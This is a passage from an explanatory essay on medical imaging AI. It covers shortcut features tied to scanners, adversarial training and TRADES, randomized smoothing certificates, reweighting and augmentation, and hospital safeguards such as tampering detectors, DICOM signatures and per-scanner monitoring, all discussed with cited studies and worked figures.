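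On all 2,000 images the product has an AUC of 0.85. The physicist then makes an unlinked set, with 50 pneumonia patients and 700 others from each machine, and the AUC is 0.78. With only 100 pneumonia patients in this set, the margin of error is about 0.05 either way, so the drop is suspicious but not conclusive. She looks at the machines separately and repeats the test after blurring the finest detail:

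| | Portable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, original images | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia patients flagged, original | 79% | 50% |
| Other patients flagged, original | 34% | 12% |
| AUC, blurred images | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia patients flagged, blurred | 58% | 50% |
| Other patients flagged, blurred | 16% | 12% |

The product flags almost three times as many patients without pneumonia on the portable machine. Blurring the images removes most of that difference and leaves the AUC on each machine unchanged. The fine detail was therefore raising the scores of nearly everyone on the portable machine, with or without pneumonia. If blurring had simply made the images harder to classify, the product should have become worse at ranking patients.

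A sceptical radiologist suggests that patients in bed have other lung diseases, which produce the fine detail. The physicist finds 40 patients without pneumonia who had X-rays on both machines within a day. The product flagged 14 of the images from the portable machine and 5 of those from the fixed one. The patients were the same, so the way staff took the images is the better explanation.

The hospital now has good evidence that the product relies on fine detail linked to the machine, although nobody there can say what the detail looks like. It can ask the developer for a shortcut test with machine type as the attribute. Blurring every image would be a poor fix on its own, because at the current threshold the product would miss 42% of the pneumonia cases on the portable machine instead of 21%.

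### The first two premises again

Auditors can test whether a model relies on a feature they cannot interpret. The practical objection holds that nobody can interpret imperceptible features (premise 1) and that nobody can audit or restrict what they cannot interpret (premise 2), so premise 2 is false for auditing. Makino and colleagues did not identify the fine detail outside the suspicious regions, but they showed that networks relied on it. Unlinked test sets, region removal and small perturbations also measure a change in output and do not require a description of the feature. For shortcut testing, auditors must name an attribute, such as age, but they do not have to explain how age appears in the pixels.

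Premise 1 is also too strong, because dermatologists identified the pink tint and a language model identified the monitor wires. But methods that name features depend more than other methods do on what a person or a language model can recognise, so they work least well on imperceptible features.

An auditor still has to guess which attribute, frequency band or region to test, so a negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. A failed test gives the hospital a reason to act even if nobody identifies the feature, but a model that passes every test may still rely on something that nobody recorded and no filter removed.

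## How to train a model to rely less on imperceptible features

A developer can retrain a pneumonia program that relies on traces of a portable X-ray machine, while a hospital can only change how it uses the program. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so to make a model ignore some features, a developer must change the training images, the loss or the model's internal values. Most of these changes somewhat reduce accuracy on images similar to the training images.

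### Adversarial training, step by step

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L is the loss on image x with label y, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those within 4/255 per pixel. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training. In practice the computer alternates between them:

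1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a tiny random change to each.
2. Calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

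A non-robust feature lowers the loss on a clean image, but the inner steps of adversarial training alter the image to reverse that feature before each weight update. Relying on the feature then raises the loss, so training reduces its influence on the model.

The inner steps may not find the worst version of an image. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who uses the same kind of gradient calculation will not do much better, a claim for which the test is good evidence but not proof.

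A weak inner attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) studied a malaria classifier that they had compressed to run on a portable microscope by rounding its numbers to 8-bit integers. The compressed model resisted single-step attacks, but multi-step attacks reduced its accuracy from 97.90% to 0.00%. It still scored 81.00% against perturbations computed on another model, so compression may hinder some attackers without access to the model, but it does not replace adversarial training.

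### What the TRADES parameters trade off

TRADES, the form of adversarial training that Mouton and colleagues used on medical images, comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change. The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error. The first penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second, the KL term, penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not either answer is correct, and β sets its weight. A model that gave the same output for every patient would have a KL term of zero, so β cannot grow without limit.

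Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a line divided into stripes that alternate between "positive" and "negative", each as wide as the perturbation bound. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no mistakes on clean data, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A small β favours the first classifier, and a large β favours the second.

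They also measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, with a bound of about 8/255:

| β | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. Going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points for a gain of only 1 point under attack. The tradeoff also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. The best β for photographs may be a poor choice for retinal scans, so a developer has to measure this tradeoff on the medical task itself.

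A larger bound ε lets the inner attack reverse more features, leaving the model fewer to use. According to *Generalist++* (2025), robustness drops sharply when the size of the perturbation is measured differently in an attack than in training, for instance by the total change across the image instead of the largest change to any pixel. A model can therefore do well in the developer's own test but badly against an attacker who spreads the change differently.

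The KL term does not use labels, so developers can apply it to scans that no doctor has annotated. Most hospital archives hold many such scans.

### What adversarial training costs in medicine

Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74% balanced accuracy under attacks that reduced ordinary networks to practically zero, but lost 2 to 12 points on clean images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, the 2025 study of retinal images, compared ordinary and TRADES-trained classifiers on much larger pictures, 224 pixels square in the case of the photographs:

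| Task | Measure | Ordinary | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, diabetic eye disease or not | Accuracy | 92.39% | 90.03% |
| Same task | Balanced accuracy | 80.67% | 74.35% |
| Retinal photographs, five grades of disease | Agreement with the labels (κ) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Retinal scans, four diagnoses | Balanced accuracy | 95.87% | 93.29% |

The loss of 2.4 points in plain accuracy can hide a larger drop in detecting disease, because about 90% of the test photographs show eyes without disease that needs referral. If both accuracy figures come from that full test set, they imply that the share of diseased eyes detected fell from about 66% to about 55%, while the share of other eyes correctly cleared fell only from about 95% to 94%. A lower decision threshold might recover some of the missed cases, but it would also cause more false alarms.

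Newer work has not removed the trade-off between robustness and clean performance. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training usually reduces clean performance, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the two as hard to balance.

Training also takes longer. Ten inner steps require ten extra passes through the network for every weight update, so *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* estimates that training takes roughly ten times as long as usual. Because of this, Mouton and colleagues tried fewer settings for some of their robust networks, which may have slightly reduced those networks' accuracy. *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training* reports a smaller gap, with ordinary training on small photographs taking about 11 hours,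 TRADES 27 and standard adversarial training 43. Once trained, the model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### Whether doctors find the explanations more meaningful

There is some reason to expect robust networks to rely less on imperceptible features than ordinary ones. Mouton and colleagues show heatmaps from both kinds of network for a CT slice of a right kidney, before and after a small perturbation. The robust network's heatmap stays on the kidney and its surroundings in both images, while the ordinary network's looks like noise and changes markedly. This is only one example, and heatmaps are weak evidence of what a model uses.

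The retinal study used classifiers to guide an image generator that adds or removes signs of diabetic eye disease. When an ordinary classifier guided the generator, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. When a robust classifier guided it, they were clearly visible and resembled the small bulges and bleeds that doctors look for. Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real photographs and 20 generated ones for disease. They were right on 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones, so the edits were medically meaningful.

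However, the ophthalmologists saw only images made with combined guidance from both classifiers, and the researchers had chosen images that earlier viewers often mistook for real ones. The researchers did not ask the doctors to compare an explanation from an ordinary model with one from a robust model. Mouton and colleagues consider it an open question whether doctors would give up accuracy for a model they could understand better.

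### A guarantee from added noise

An adversarially trained model may still be fooled by a stronger attack than the one its developer used. Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the predicted label. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible general guarantee for this method.

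The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs them all through f, and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose f gives the top answer with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then g returns the same label for every change to the image whose total size is below

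R = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the shift is small compared with σ, the new cloud covers almost the same region as the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two classes, the classifier that would lose the most votes from such a shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it. Even for this classifier, the top answer's probability falls only to Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − size/σ ), which stays above one half as long as the size of the shift is below σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). The proof requires no assumptions about f, so the guarantee holds for a network of any design.

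For example, take a greyscale scan of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness running from 0 to 1. The noise has σ = 0.25, and f gives one answer for 90% of the noisy copies and another for 10%. Then

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32.

If an attacker changes all 50,176 pixels by the same amount d, the total size of the change is 224 × d. The guarantee therefore covers a change of up to 0.32/224 ≈ 0.0014 per pixel, or about 0.4 of a grey level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. If the attacker changes only one pixel, it could change by about 82 levels without changing the label.

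This radius is very small for a change spread over a whole scan. Brightening every pixel by one grey level gives a total change of 0.88, which already exceeds the radius. Changing every pixel by 4/255, the bound in most of the medical experiments, gives 3.5, about eleven times the radius. The smoothed classifier's prediction might well stay the same under such changes, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

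Adding more noise increases the radius but degrades the image. Cohen and colleagues estimate pA from 100,000 noisy copies, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if the model classifies every copy the same way. To cover 4/255 on this scan, σ would have to be at least 0.92, almost the full range from black to white. On ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy on clean photographs and certified 49% as correct within a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 44%, and only 12% of photographs were certified as correct within a radius of 3.0. Larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which should help with full-size scans.

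Computing the certificate for one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of that time. Returning only a label took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but at that setting g returned no label for 12% of images because the leading label was not far enough ahead.

### What the certificate leaves open

The guarantee covers only the label's stability, so the label can still be wrong or the scan altered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an adversarial image can itself be certified, in which case the certificate guarantees that the wrong label is stable. A program that labelled every patient healthy would be certified on every scan, because its output never changes. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be, and can search elsewhere.

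The theorem doesn't cover rotations, blur or most changes of scanner, because they alter the pixels by far more than the radius R. Even within R, the model's confidence may change while its label stays the same. This matters in hospitals that use the confidence score to decide whose scan a doctor reads first.

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) tried to bound how far confidence can drift from accuracy. They grouped predictions by confidence and tested the bound on 11 medical tasks with small images, using perturbations of total size 0.1. On eight tasks whose test images resembled the training images, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the groups. But it relies on a local approximation, and for two of the networks it differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is useful as a warning, but a hospital could not treat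 it as a guarantee, as it could Cohen's theorem.

### Breaking the link between hospital and diagnosis

Adversarial training and smoothing change how a model responds to small perturbations. Shortcuts such as scanner traces need a different method, because the developer wants the model to ignore them even in unperturbed images.

The most direct remedy is to balance the data, so that pneumonia is equally common at every hospital in the training set. Developers rarely have enough images to discard the surplus, so they can weight them instead. Each image from hospital s with diagnosis y gets the weight

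w = P(y) · P(s) / P(y, s),

which is the share of such images there would be if hospital and diagnosis were independent, divided by the actual share.

In the earlier example, hospitals A and B have 100 X-rays each, and pneumonia appears in 40 from A and 5 from B. Each pneumonia image gets a weight of 0.56 if it is from A and 4.5 if it is from B. Each hospital then contributes the equivalent of 22.5 pneumonia cases, and the AUC of a classifier that recognised only the hospital would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 on the weighted data. But five patients from B now carry half the total weight for pneumonia, and the model may memorise their particular X-rays. Weighting works well only if every combination of hospital and diagnosis has a reasonable number of patients.

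Often the developer cannot obtain the other hospital's images. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by how much access to data the developer has. Hospitals that may share data can train one model on all of it. If privacy rules forbid sharing, each hospital can train locally and exchange only the model (federated learning). A hospital can also adapt a finished model to its own scans. If nobody has images from the future site, the developer can only train the model to handle variation in general. Su and colleagues find that the methods help less when less information about the new site is available.

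### Varying the appearance, or removing detail

Augmentation means randomly altering training images while keeping their labels. If the same tumour appears with many different tints, the tint stops predicting the diagnosis. Hospitals need this because differences in staining and scanning can still significantly change how current pathology models behave (Al-Asi, Yilmaz and colleagues, *Pathology Foundation Models*, 2026).

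Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, applied two to five alterations to each training image of tissue, from a long list including changes to blur, hue, contrast and the strength of each colour channel. Before training any network, they set the range of each alteration as wide as they could, to avoid tuning the method to one dataset. They then tested the networks on slides from other hospitals and on copies of a test set that they had altered themselves. They knew exactly how each copy differed from the original, so they could attribute any drop in performance to that difference, which a test on another hospital's slides does not allow.

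Their networks performed consistently across these tests and beat networks trained with standard augmentation by up to 50 percentage points of AUC, though the typical gain was presumably smaller. The tests varied the two tissue dyes, which the training method did not simulate directly. Some of the protection therefore seems to extend beyond the alterations used in training, as it did with Di Salvo and colleagues' simulated faults.

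A developer can also limit the model to certain frequencies by filtering every image the same way during training and use. Makino and colleagues' mammogram experiment suggests this is reasonable for soft tissue lesions but not for microcalcifications, where a model trained on blurred images would miss specks that a radiologist can see. Filtering would also do little to stop a model from identifying a patient's race, because Gichoya and colleagues found that models could do so from either the broad patterns or the fine detail of X-rays.

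### Training that removes an attribute

If the developer has recorded the attribute, such as the scanner or the patient's age, training can push the model to forget it. The network gets an additional output that predicts the attribute, as in Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing, and the inner layers train on

loss = diagnosis loss − μ · attribute loss,

while the additional output trains to lower the attribute loss as usual. The minus sign rewards the inner layers for making the attribute hard to predict, and μ sets how much diagnostic accuracy the developer will risk for that.

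The removal may be less complete than it looks. Kim and colleagues, and Fel and colleagues, removed only the information that a linear formula could extract, and a nonlinear probe still recovered the attribute. Complete removal could also harm diagnosis. Age affects the probability of many diseases, so a model that retains no information about age may diagnose them less accurately.

### Why a correction at one hospital may not hold at another

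Yang and colleagues tested whether such corrections still work at other hospitals. The 2024 journal version of their study covers X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, and includes six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Correcting demographic shortcuts during training reduced the differences in error rates between groups on data like the training data, with little loss of accuracy. But the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at other hospitals.

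Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate).

Suppose training has equalised a model's miss rates, so that at the original hospital it misses 20% of ill patients in both the younger and older age groups. At a new hospital, staff X-ray most older patients in bed with an unfamiliar machine. The model now misses 35% of ill older patients and 24% of ill younger ones, a gap of 11 percentage points. The original training could not have prevented this gap, because the training data contained no information about how the new machine would affect each group.

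Yang and colleagues also found that the models that encoded demographic attributes least tended to be the fairest at new sites. They suggest choosing the candidate model with the least demographic encoding when the developer has no data from the future hospital. Later results cast some doubt on this advice. Sutariya and Petersen reduced the encoding of race without narrowing the gap in diagnostic AUC, and Kim and colleagues found that how strongly a model encodes an attribute is a poor guide to how much that attribute affects diagnosis. Low encoding is probably a reasonable way to choose between otherwise similar models, but the hospital still has to measure error rates by group on its own patients.

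### Why no method covers all three kinds of feature

Suppose scanner A makes images 20 grey levels brighter than scanner B does, and most patients scanned on A are ill. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 4 levels can darken A's images and brighten B's, but a difference of 12 levels remains. Brightness is therefore a robustly useful feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, and adversarial training does not discourage its use. Training may even increase the model's reliance on brightness, because the model can no longer rely on weaker signs of disease that the attack used in training can reverse.

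Balancing the data stops a model from gaining accuracy by recognising the scanner, but faint textures that accompany the disease itself still predict it, and an attacker can still reverse them. Removing one shortcut may also lead the model to rely on another, as Hill and colleagues saw with knee X-rays.

Neither approach handles signals outside human vision well, and a lens filter that blocks them works better. An infrared patch on a stop sign, for example, is far stronger than the perturbations used in adversarial training, and most of Zimmer and colleagues' simulated attacks still succeeded after that training.

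### Choosing for a particular setting

The choice depends on what is most likely to go wrong where the model will run:

| Setting | Change in training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles the images could profit from a wrong answer, as with insurance claims | Adversarial training, with a bound that matches the expected attack | Lower accuracy on clean images and longer training |
| The model will meet new hospitals, scanners or dyes | Wide augmentation and data from several sites | Possible loss of signs that depend on colour or fine detail |
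| A recorded attribute predicts the diagnosis only because of how staff collected the images | Balanced or weighted data, then attribute removal if tests still find reliance | A few patients may carry much of the weight |
| One site with stable equipment, and a doctor who reads every image | Ordinary training | No protection if conditions change |

For adversarial training, a rough calculation can show whether the cost is worth paying. Let a be the accuracy that it loses on clean images and b the accuracy that it gains on affected ones. If a share q of the images is affected, the two balance when

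q = a / (a + b).

Based on Mouton and colleagues' figures for tissue slides and retinal scans, the ordinary network remains more accurate overall until attackers alter about 15% to 18% of all images. For accidental faults such as blur and stains, the threshold is about 24% to 37%. Few hospitals face attacks on nearly that large a share of their images. Faults are more common, but augmentation may protect against them with a smaller loss of accuracy, which would raise the threshold further.

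*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues that worst-case attacks may represent clinical practice poorly. It measures how often a prediction stays correct under random, realistic faults. A network with 90.68% accuracy on clean tissue images scored 66.03% on this measure when the images were out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. A developer who tested only resistance to attack would miss this weakness, even though a hospital is much more likely to encounter such faults than an attack.

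The case against restricting a model to robust features is therefore strong where the data are stable. A model that loses 12 percentage points of accuracy makes 12 more mistakes in every 100 patients from the first day of use, to protect against an attack that may never come. If some of the non-robust features are real signs of disease, the model also loses information that would have helped those patients.

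However, this calculation counts all errors equally, and attackers do not choose images at random. An insurance fraudster needs to alter only the borderline scans that lead to payment, so manipulating far fewer than 15% of images could do serious financial harm while barely changing average accuracy. A developer facing this risk should consider the harm from manipulated scans, and may reasonably accept a less accurate model. A hospital that runs the model on its own scanners, with a radiologist reading each image, has much less reason to accept lower accuracy until it replaces the scanners.

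## How to protect a medical imaging system in daily use

A hospital cannot retrain a closed diagnostic program it has bought, but it can add safeguards around the program without knowing which features the model relies on. With the vendor's help, it can filter images before the model receives them, test them for tampering and check their origin. It can also track how the results change over time and decide how doctors use them.

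### Filtering images on the way in

Smoothing an image slightly may remove an attacker's fine adjustments and leave the anatomy intact. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tested this on a program that outlines thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. They trained it on 140 nodules and tested it on 31 others, all from one hospital. The score was the Dice coefficient,

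Dice = 2 × overlap / (area of the program's outline + area of the radiologist's outline),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. On unaltered images it averaged 0.76.

The researchers then attacked the program in two ways. A speckle attack added grain like that of ordinary ultrasound, mostly near the edge of the program's outline. A frequency attack disturbed medium-scale texture across the image. The attacker could submit 500 trial versions of an image and saw only the resulting outlines, not the model's parameters. However, the attacker also used the radiologist's outline to guide the search, and a real attacker might not have that outline.

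The table gives the average Dice score under attack with each of three filters, and the average share of the lost score that the filter recovered:

| Filter | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Light blur, then removal of isolated odd pixels | 0.57 (35.6% recovered) | 0.67 (20.6%) |
| Average over five randomly resized and blurred copies | 0.55 (29.3%) | 0.67 (16.9%) |
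| Weighted vote over five randomly altered copies | 0.55 (28.2%) | 0.66 (8.1%) |

All three filters significantly improved the score under the speckle attack, but even the best left almost two thirds of the damage. None made a significant difference under the frequency attack. With only 31 test images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects that small, so Dietrich and McShannon rightly call this result inconclusive.

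None of the filters lowered the Dice score on unaltered images by more than about 0.003, but the blur filter made the program draw larger outlines. The share of the outlined area that was really nodule fell from 0.81 to 0.76, while the share of the nodule inside the outline rose from 0.76 to 0.81, and the two changes cancelled out in the score. A similar shift appeared under the frequency attack, so some of the apparent recovery there may come from larger outlines rather than from removing the perturbation. If a hospital installed this filter between a patient's two visits, a stable nodule might seem to have grown.

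A filter can also remove signs of disease. Makino and colleagues' networks needed fine detail to recognise specks of calcium in mammograms, and a blur strong enough to disrupt an attack might erase some of that detail. Filtering also cannot restore a tumour that a forger has removed, and light smoothing will not hide a scanner trace that also appears in the image's broad patterns.

### Testing images for tampering

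Random noise disrupts the coordinated changes in a perturbation much more than it disrupts the picture of a lung. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, built a detector on this difference. It runs an image through the model, adds weak random noise (a strength of 0.03 worked best overall), runs it again and compares the two outputs. It repeats the noise step eight times and takes the median, in case one draw of noise has an unusual effect. If the output has moved by more than a threshold θ, the detector flags the image. The threshold is

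θ = 2 × std(t),

where t is the change that the same noise causes in the output for unaltered images, and std is the standard deviation. The method needs no second model and no retraining, so a vendor could add it to an existing product.

The tests covered three networks and four kinds of attack, using chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of unaltered ones. Its detection rate ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, and the paper's abstract gives the 99.8% figure.

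These rates cover only images that the model first classified correctly and that the attack then pushed into the wrong class. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible because they do no harm. But when the researchers counted all 624 test images for one network tested on chest X-rays, detection fell from about 99% to 86.1%.

In the same experiment, the detector was weaker on images that the model had originally scored less accurately. It caught 98.0% of the alterations to the 429 images the model had originally scored within 0.2 of the correct answer, but only about 80% of the alterations to the 128 images with scores between 0.2 and 0.5 away. A fraudster would most want to alter borderline scans like these.

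Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that their detector will work less well against visible patches, which weak noise hardly changes. It would probably also miss a well-forged tumour, because the model's answer is correct for the forged image and so should be stable.

### Attackers who know the defence

Both studies created their altered images against an unprotected model and only then added the defence, so their results apply to attackers who do not know the defence exists. An informed attacker can treat the model and its defence as a single system and look for an image change that gets past both.

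Suppose an attacker has 20 different perturbations that all fool the model, and a detector has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The detector would score about 95% in a fixed test, but if the attacker has a copy of it, they can try all 20 in private and send the hospital one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A search aimed at the detector's weaknesses should succeed more often than trying perturbations at random.

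Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that noise makes such an attack infeasible, but they did not test this, and other evidence is against it. Researchers have designed patterns for road signs that still fool vision systems when the angle and lighting vary, and random noise is another kind of variation. An adversarial image can even receive a randomized smoothing certificate, which requires the wrong answer to persist under random noise. The defence could still make attacks harder, because a perturbation that survives noise may have to be larger and so easier to see. Finding out how much harder would require testing the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

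Hospitals and vendors can make attacks that rely on repeated submissions harder by limiting how many images each user may submit and checking for long runs of nearly identical ones. The thyroid attacks needed up to 500 submissions per clip. These measures would not stop an attacker who develops altered images on a different model and relies on them to fool this one too.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

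Even a very accurate detector can be impractical when tampering is rare. Suppose an attacker has altered one image in 100,000, and a detector is 99% sensitive and 99% specific, meaning that it catches 99% of altered images and clears 99% of unaltered ones. Then

expected true alarms = 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

expected false alarms = 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

A hospital that produces 500 images a day would have about five false alarms a day and one real alarm in 200 days. Its staff would probably stop investigating alarms long before the real one. The noise detector, with its 3.0% false alarm rate, would raise about 3,000 false alarms over those 200 days instead of 1,000.

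Even if a detector caught every altered image, more than half of its alarms would be false unless it wrongly flagged at most about one in 100,000 unaltered images. Tests on 31 nodules or 624 X-rays are too small to establish a rate that low.

The same detector is much more useful where tampering is more common. If one in 100 scans sent with a certain type of insurance claim were altered, half of the alarms would be correct, and an insurer could afford to investigate them. A hospital can also reduce the work each false alarm creates. If the scanner still holds the original file, a computer can compare the two copies and dismiss the alarm when they match.

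### Signing images at the scanner

A digital signature can reveal an alteration of any size, whatever its effect on the model. When a scanner creates an image, its software computes a short fingerprint of the data and encrypts it with a private key. The receiving system decrypts the fingerprint with the matching public key and compares it with a new one computed from the image it received. The two will differ if even one pixel has changed by one grey level.

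The DICOM standard has included digital signatures since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020). If a device signs the images it creates, DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2024) requires the signature to cover, among other things, the pixels, the equipment details and the identification numbers of the image and the examination. The signature doesn't have to cover the patient's name, though a manufacturer may include it. If the name isn't covered, somebody could put another patient's name on a scan and the signature would still be valid.

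A technician or doctor who approves an image can add another signature. Under DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), this signature also covers any details the person could check on the screen, and it shows that the pixels have not changed since the person saw them.

DICOM's rules for using signatures also apply to systems that handle the image later, if those systems claim to follow them. These systems must protect stored images against tampering and check signatures wherever possible. Before sending an image on, they must remove signatures that permitted formatting changes may have broken, then sign the data they were able to verify. The AI software may therefore receive a signature from the hospital's archive (PACS) instead of the scanner. If so, its protection also depends on the archive.

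A signature check can fail without an attack. Zhang, Ge and colleagues note in *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* that, for some compressed images, the way a file divides up the pixel data can change in transit and invalidate the signature. Their March 2026 draft would also add modern algorithms and certificates, since the current rules still allow outdated ones. Signatures also expire, typically after a few years, and re-signing a large archive is impractical. Eichelberg and colleagues describe certified timestamps as one alternative, although these eventually expire too.

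If a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can alter an image and delete its signature rather than break it. A missing signature therefore has to trigger a warning, as Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding hacked DICOM images* advises, but the warning is useful only once nearly every scanner signs its images.

Invisible watermarks, which hide information in the pixels, are harder to remove. RSNA lists them among the recommended safeguards against fake X-rays, together with signatures linked to the technologist who took the image. But a watermark slightly degrades the image, and no common standard exists. A watermark is also an imperceptible feature, and Eichelberg and colleagues warn that a network may learn to use it as a shortcut if only some of the training images carry one.

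### What a valid signature proves

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on establishing the origin of digital media, notes that nobody can change a signed statement about a file's origin without breaking the signature, but that the statement may have been inaccurate from the start. The same applies to scans. A valid signature on an X-ray proves only that the signed data have not changed since a particular key signed them. The wrong patient may have been in the machine, the exposure may have been inadequate, or there may have been a patch on the lens. Anyone who steals the key can also sign forgeries. Nor does a signature stop a model from relying on shortcuts such as the scanner's own trace, because that trace is part of the signed data.

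Signing appears to be rare. In *Medical Image Integrity Issues* (2024), Clunie, who edits the DICOM standard, describes integrity checks such as signatures as "unusual, unnecessary, expensive", and says that hospitals usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient. Reliable storage protects against accidental damage, but not against an employee who deliberately alters a file. In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues wrote that most scanners did not support signatures, and described a workaround in which a very small computer beside the scanner signs each image before passing it on.

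More recent evidence also shows weak security in DICOM systems generally. For *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) searched the internet in October 2025 for medical systems that strangers could reach. Of the DICOM systems they found, only 4.6% supported encrypted connections, and 1,780 gave access to patient records without checking who was asking. Another 397 used software with known flaws that let an attacker write image files, which allows tampering more directly than viewing them does. The researchers conclude that hospitals do not use DICOM's security features and that software often lacks them.

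These searches of exposed systems did not count signed images and provide little evidence about well-protected systems. Some of the systems they found were decoys set up to study attackers. Still, the problem persists. Four weeks after Brüggemann and colleagues sent warnings covering 5,806 systems, the number of exposed DICOM systems had fallen by only 1.64%.

### Keeping intruders out

Where scanners do not sign images, a hospital depends mostly on ordinary computer security. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) endorsed guidelines for this in August 2025. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* summarises the main measures. Hospitals should control access to equipment and data, encrypt and back up files, and put firewalls around the network. They should also switch off unused ports, allow only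 approved programs to run, and install security updates regularly. Teams that include doctors and IT staff should prepare for an attack and rehearse the response.

Four co-authors presented the guidelines at SIIM's 2026 meeting. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), one of them warned that staff should never load discs or USB drives directly into a hospital's system without a careful check. He was concerned about malicious software, but a virus scan would not detect an altered image.

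These measures deal mainly with ransomware and stolen data, which is reasonable because both are common. The FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US healthcare in 2025. Many of the measures would also keep out an intruder who wanted to alter scans, but they offer little protection against a clinic that perturbs its own images before sending them to an insurer.

### Monitoring each site, scanner and software version

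Accidental failures need a different safeguard, since a correctly signed image on a secure network can still come from a scanner whose images the model handles badly. A hospital can look for these failures by recording every result with the site, the scanner, and the versions of the scanner's software and the model. It can then compare how often the model flags patients across sites, scanners and versions.

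A hypothetical hospital has four X-ray machines that each produce 500 images a week, and the program normally flags 10% of them. After a software update on one machine, the program flags 16% of that machine's images and still flags 10% from the other three. The overall rate rises only to 11.5%. That rise is 2.2 times the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) and easy to dismiss. On the updated machine alone, the rise is 4.5 times the standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

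Making more comparisons also produces more false alarms. Checking four machines every week gives 208 comparisons a year. If the hospital investigated every change of more than two standard errors, chance alone would cause about ten investigations a year. A stricter threshold avoids most of these but takes longer to detect a small change.

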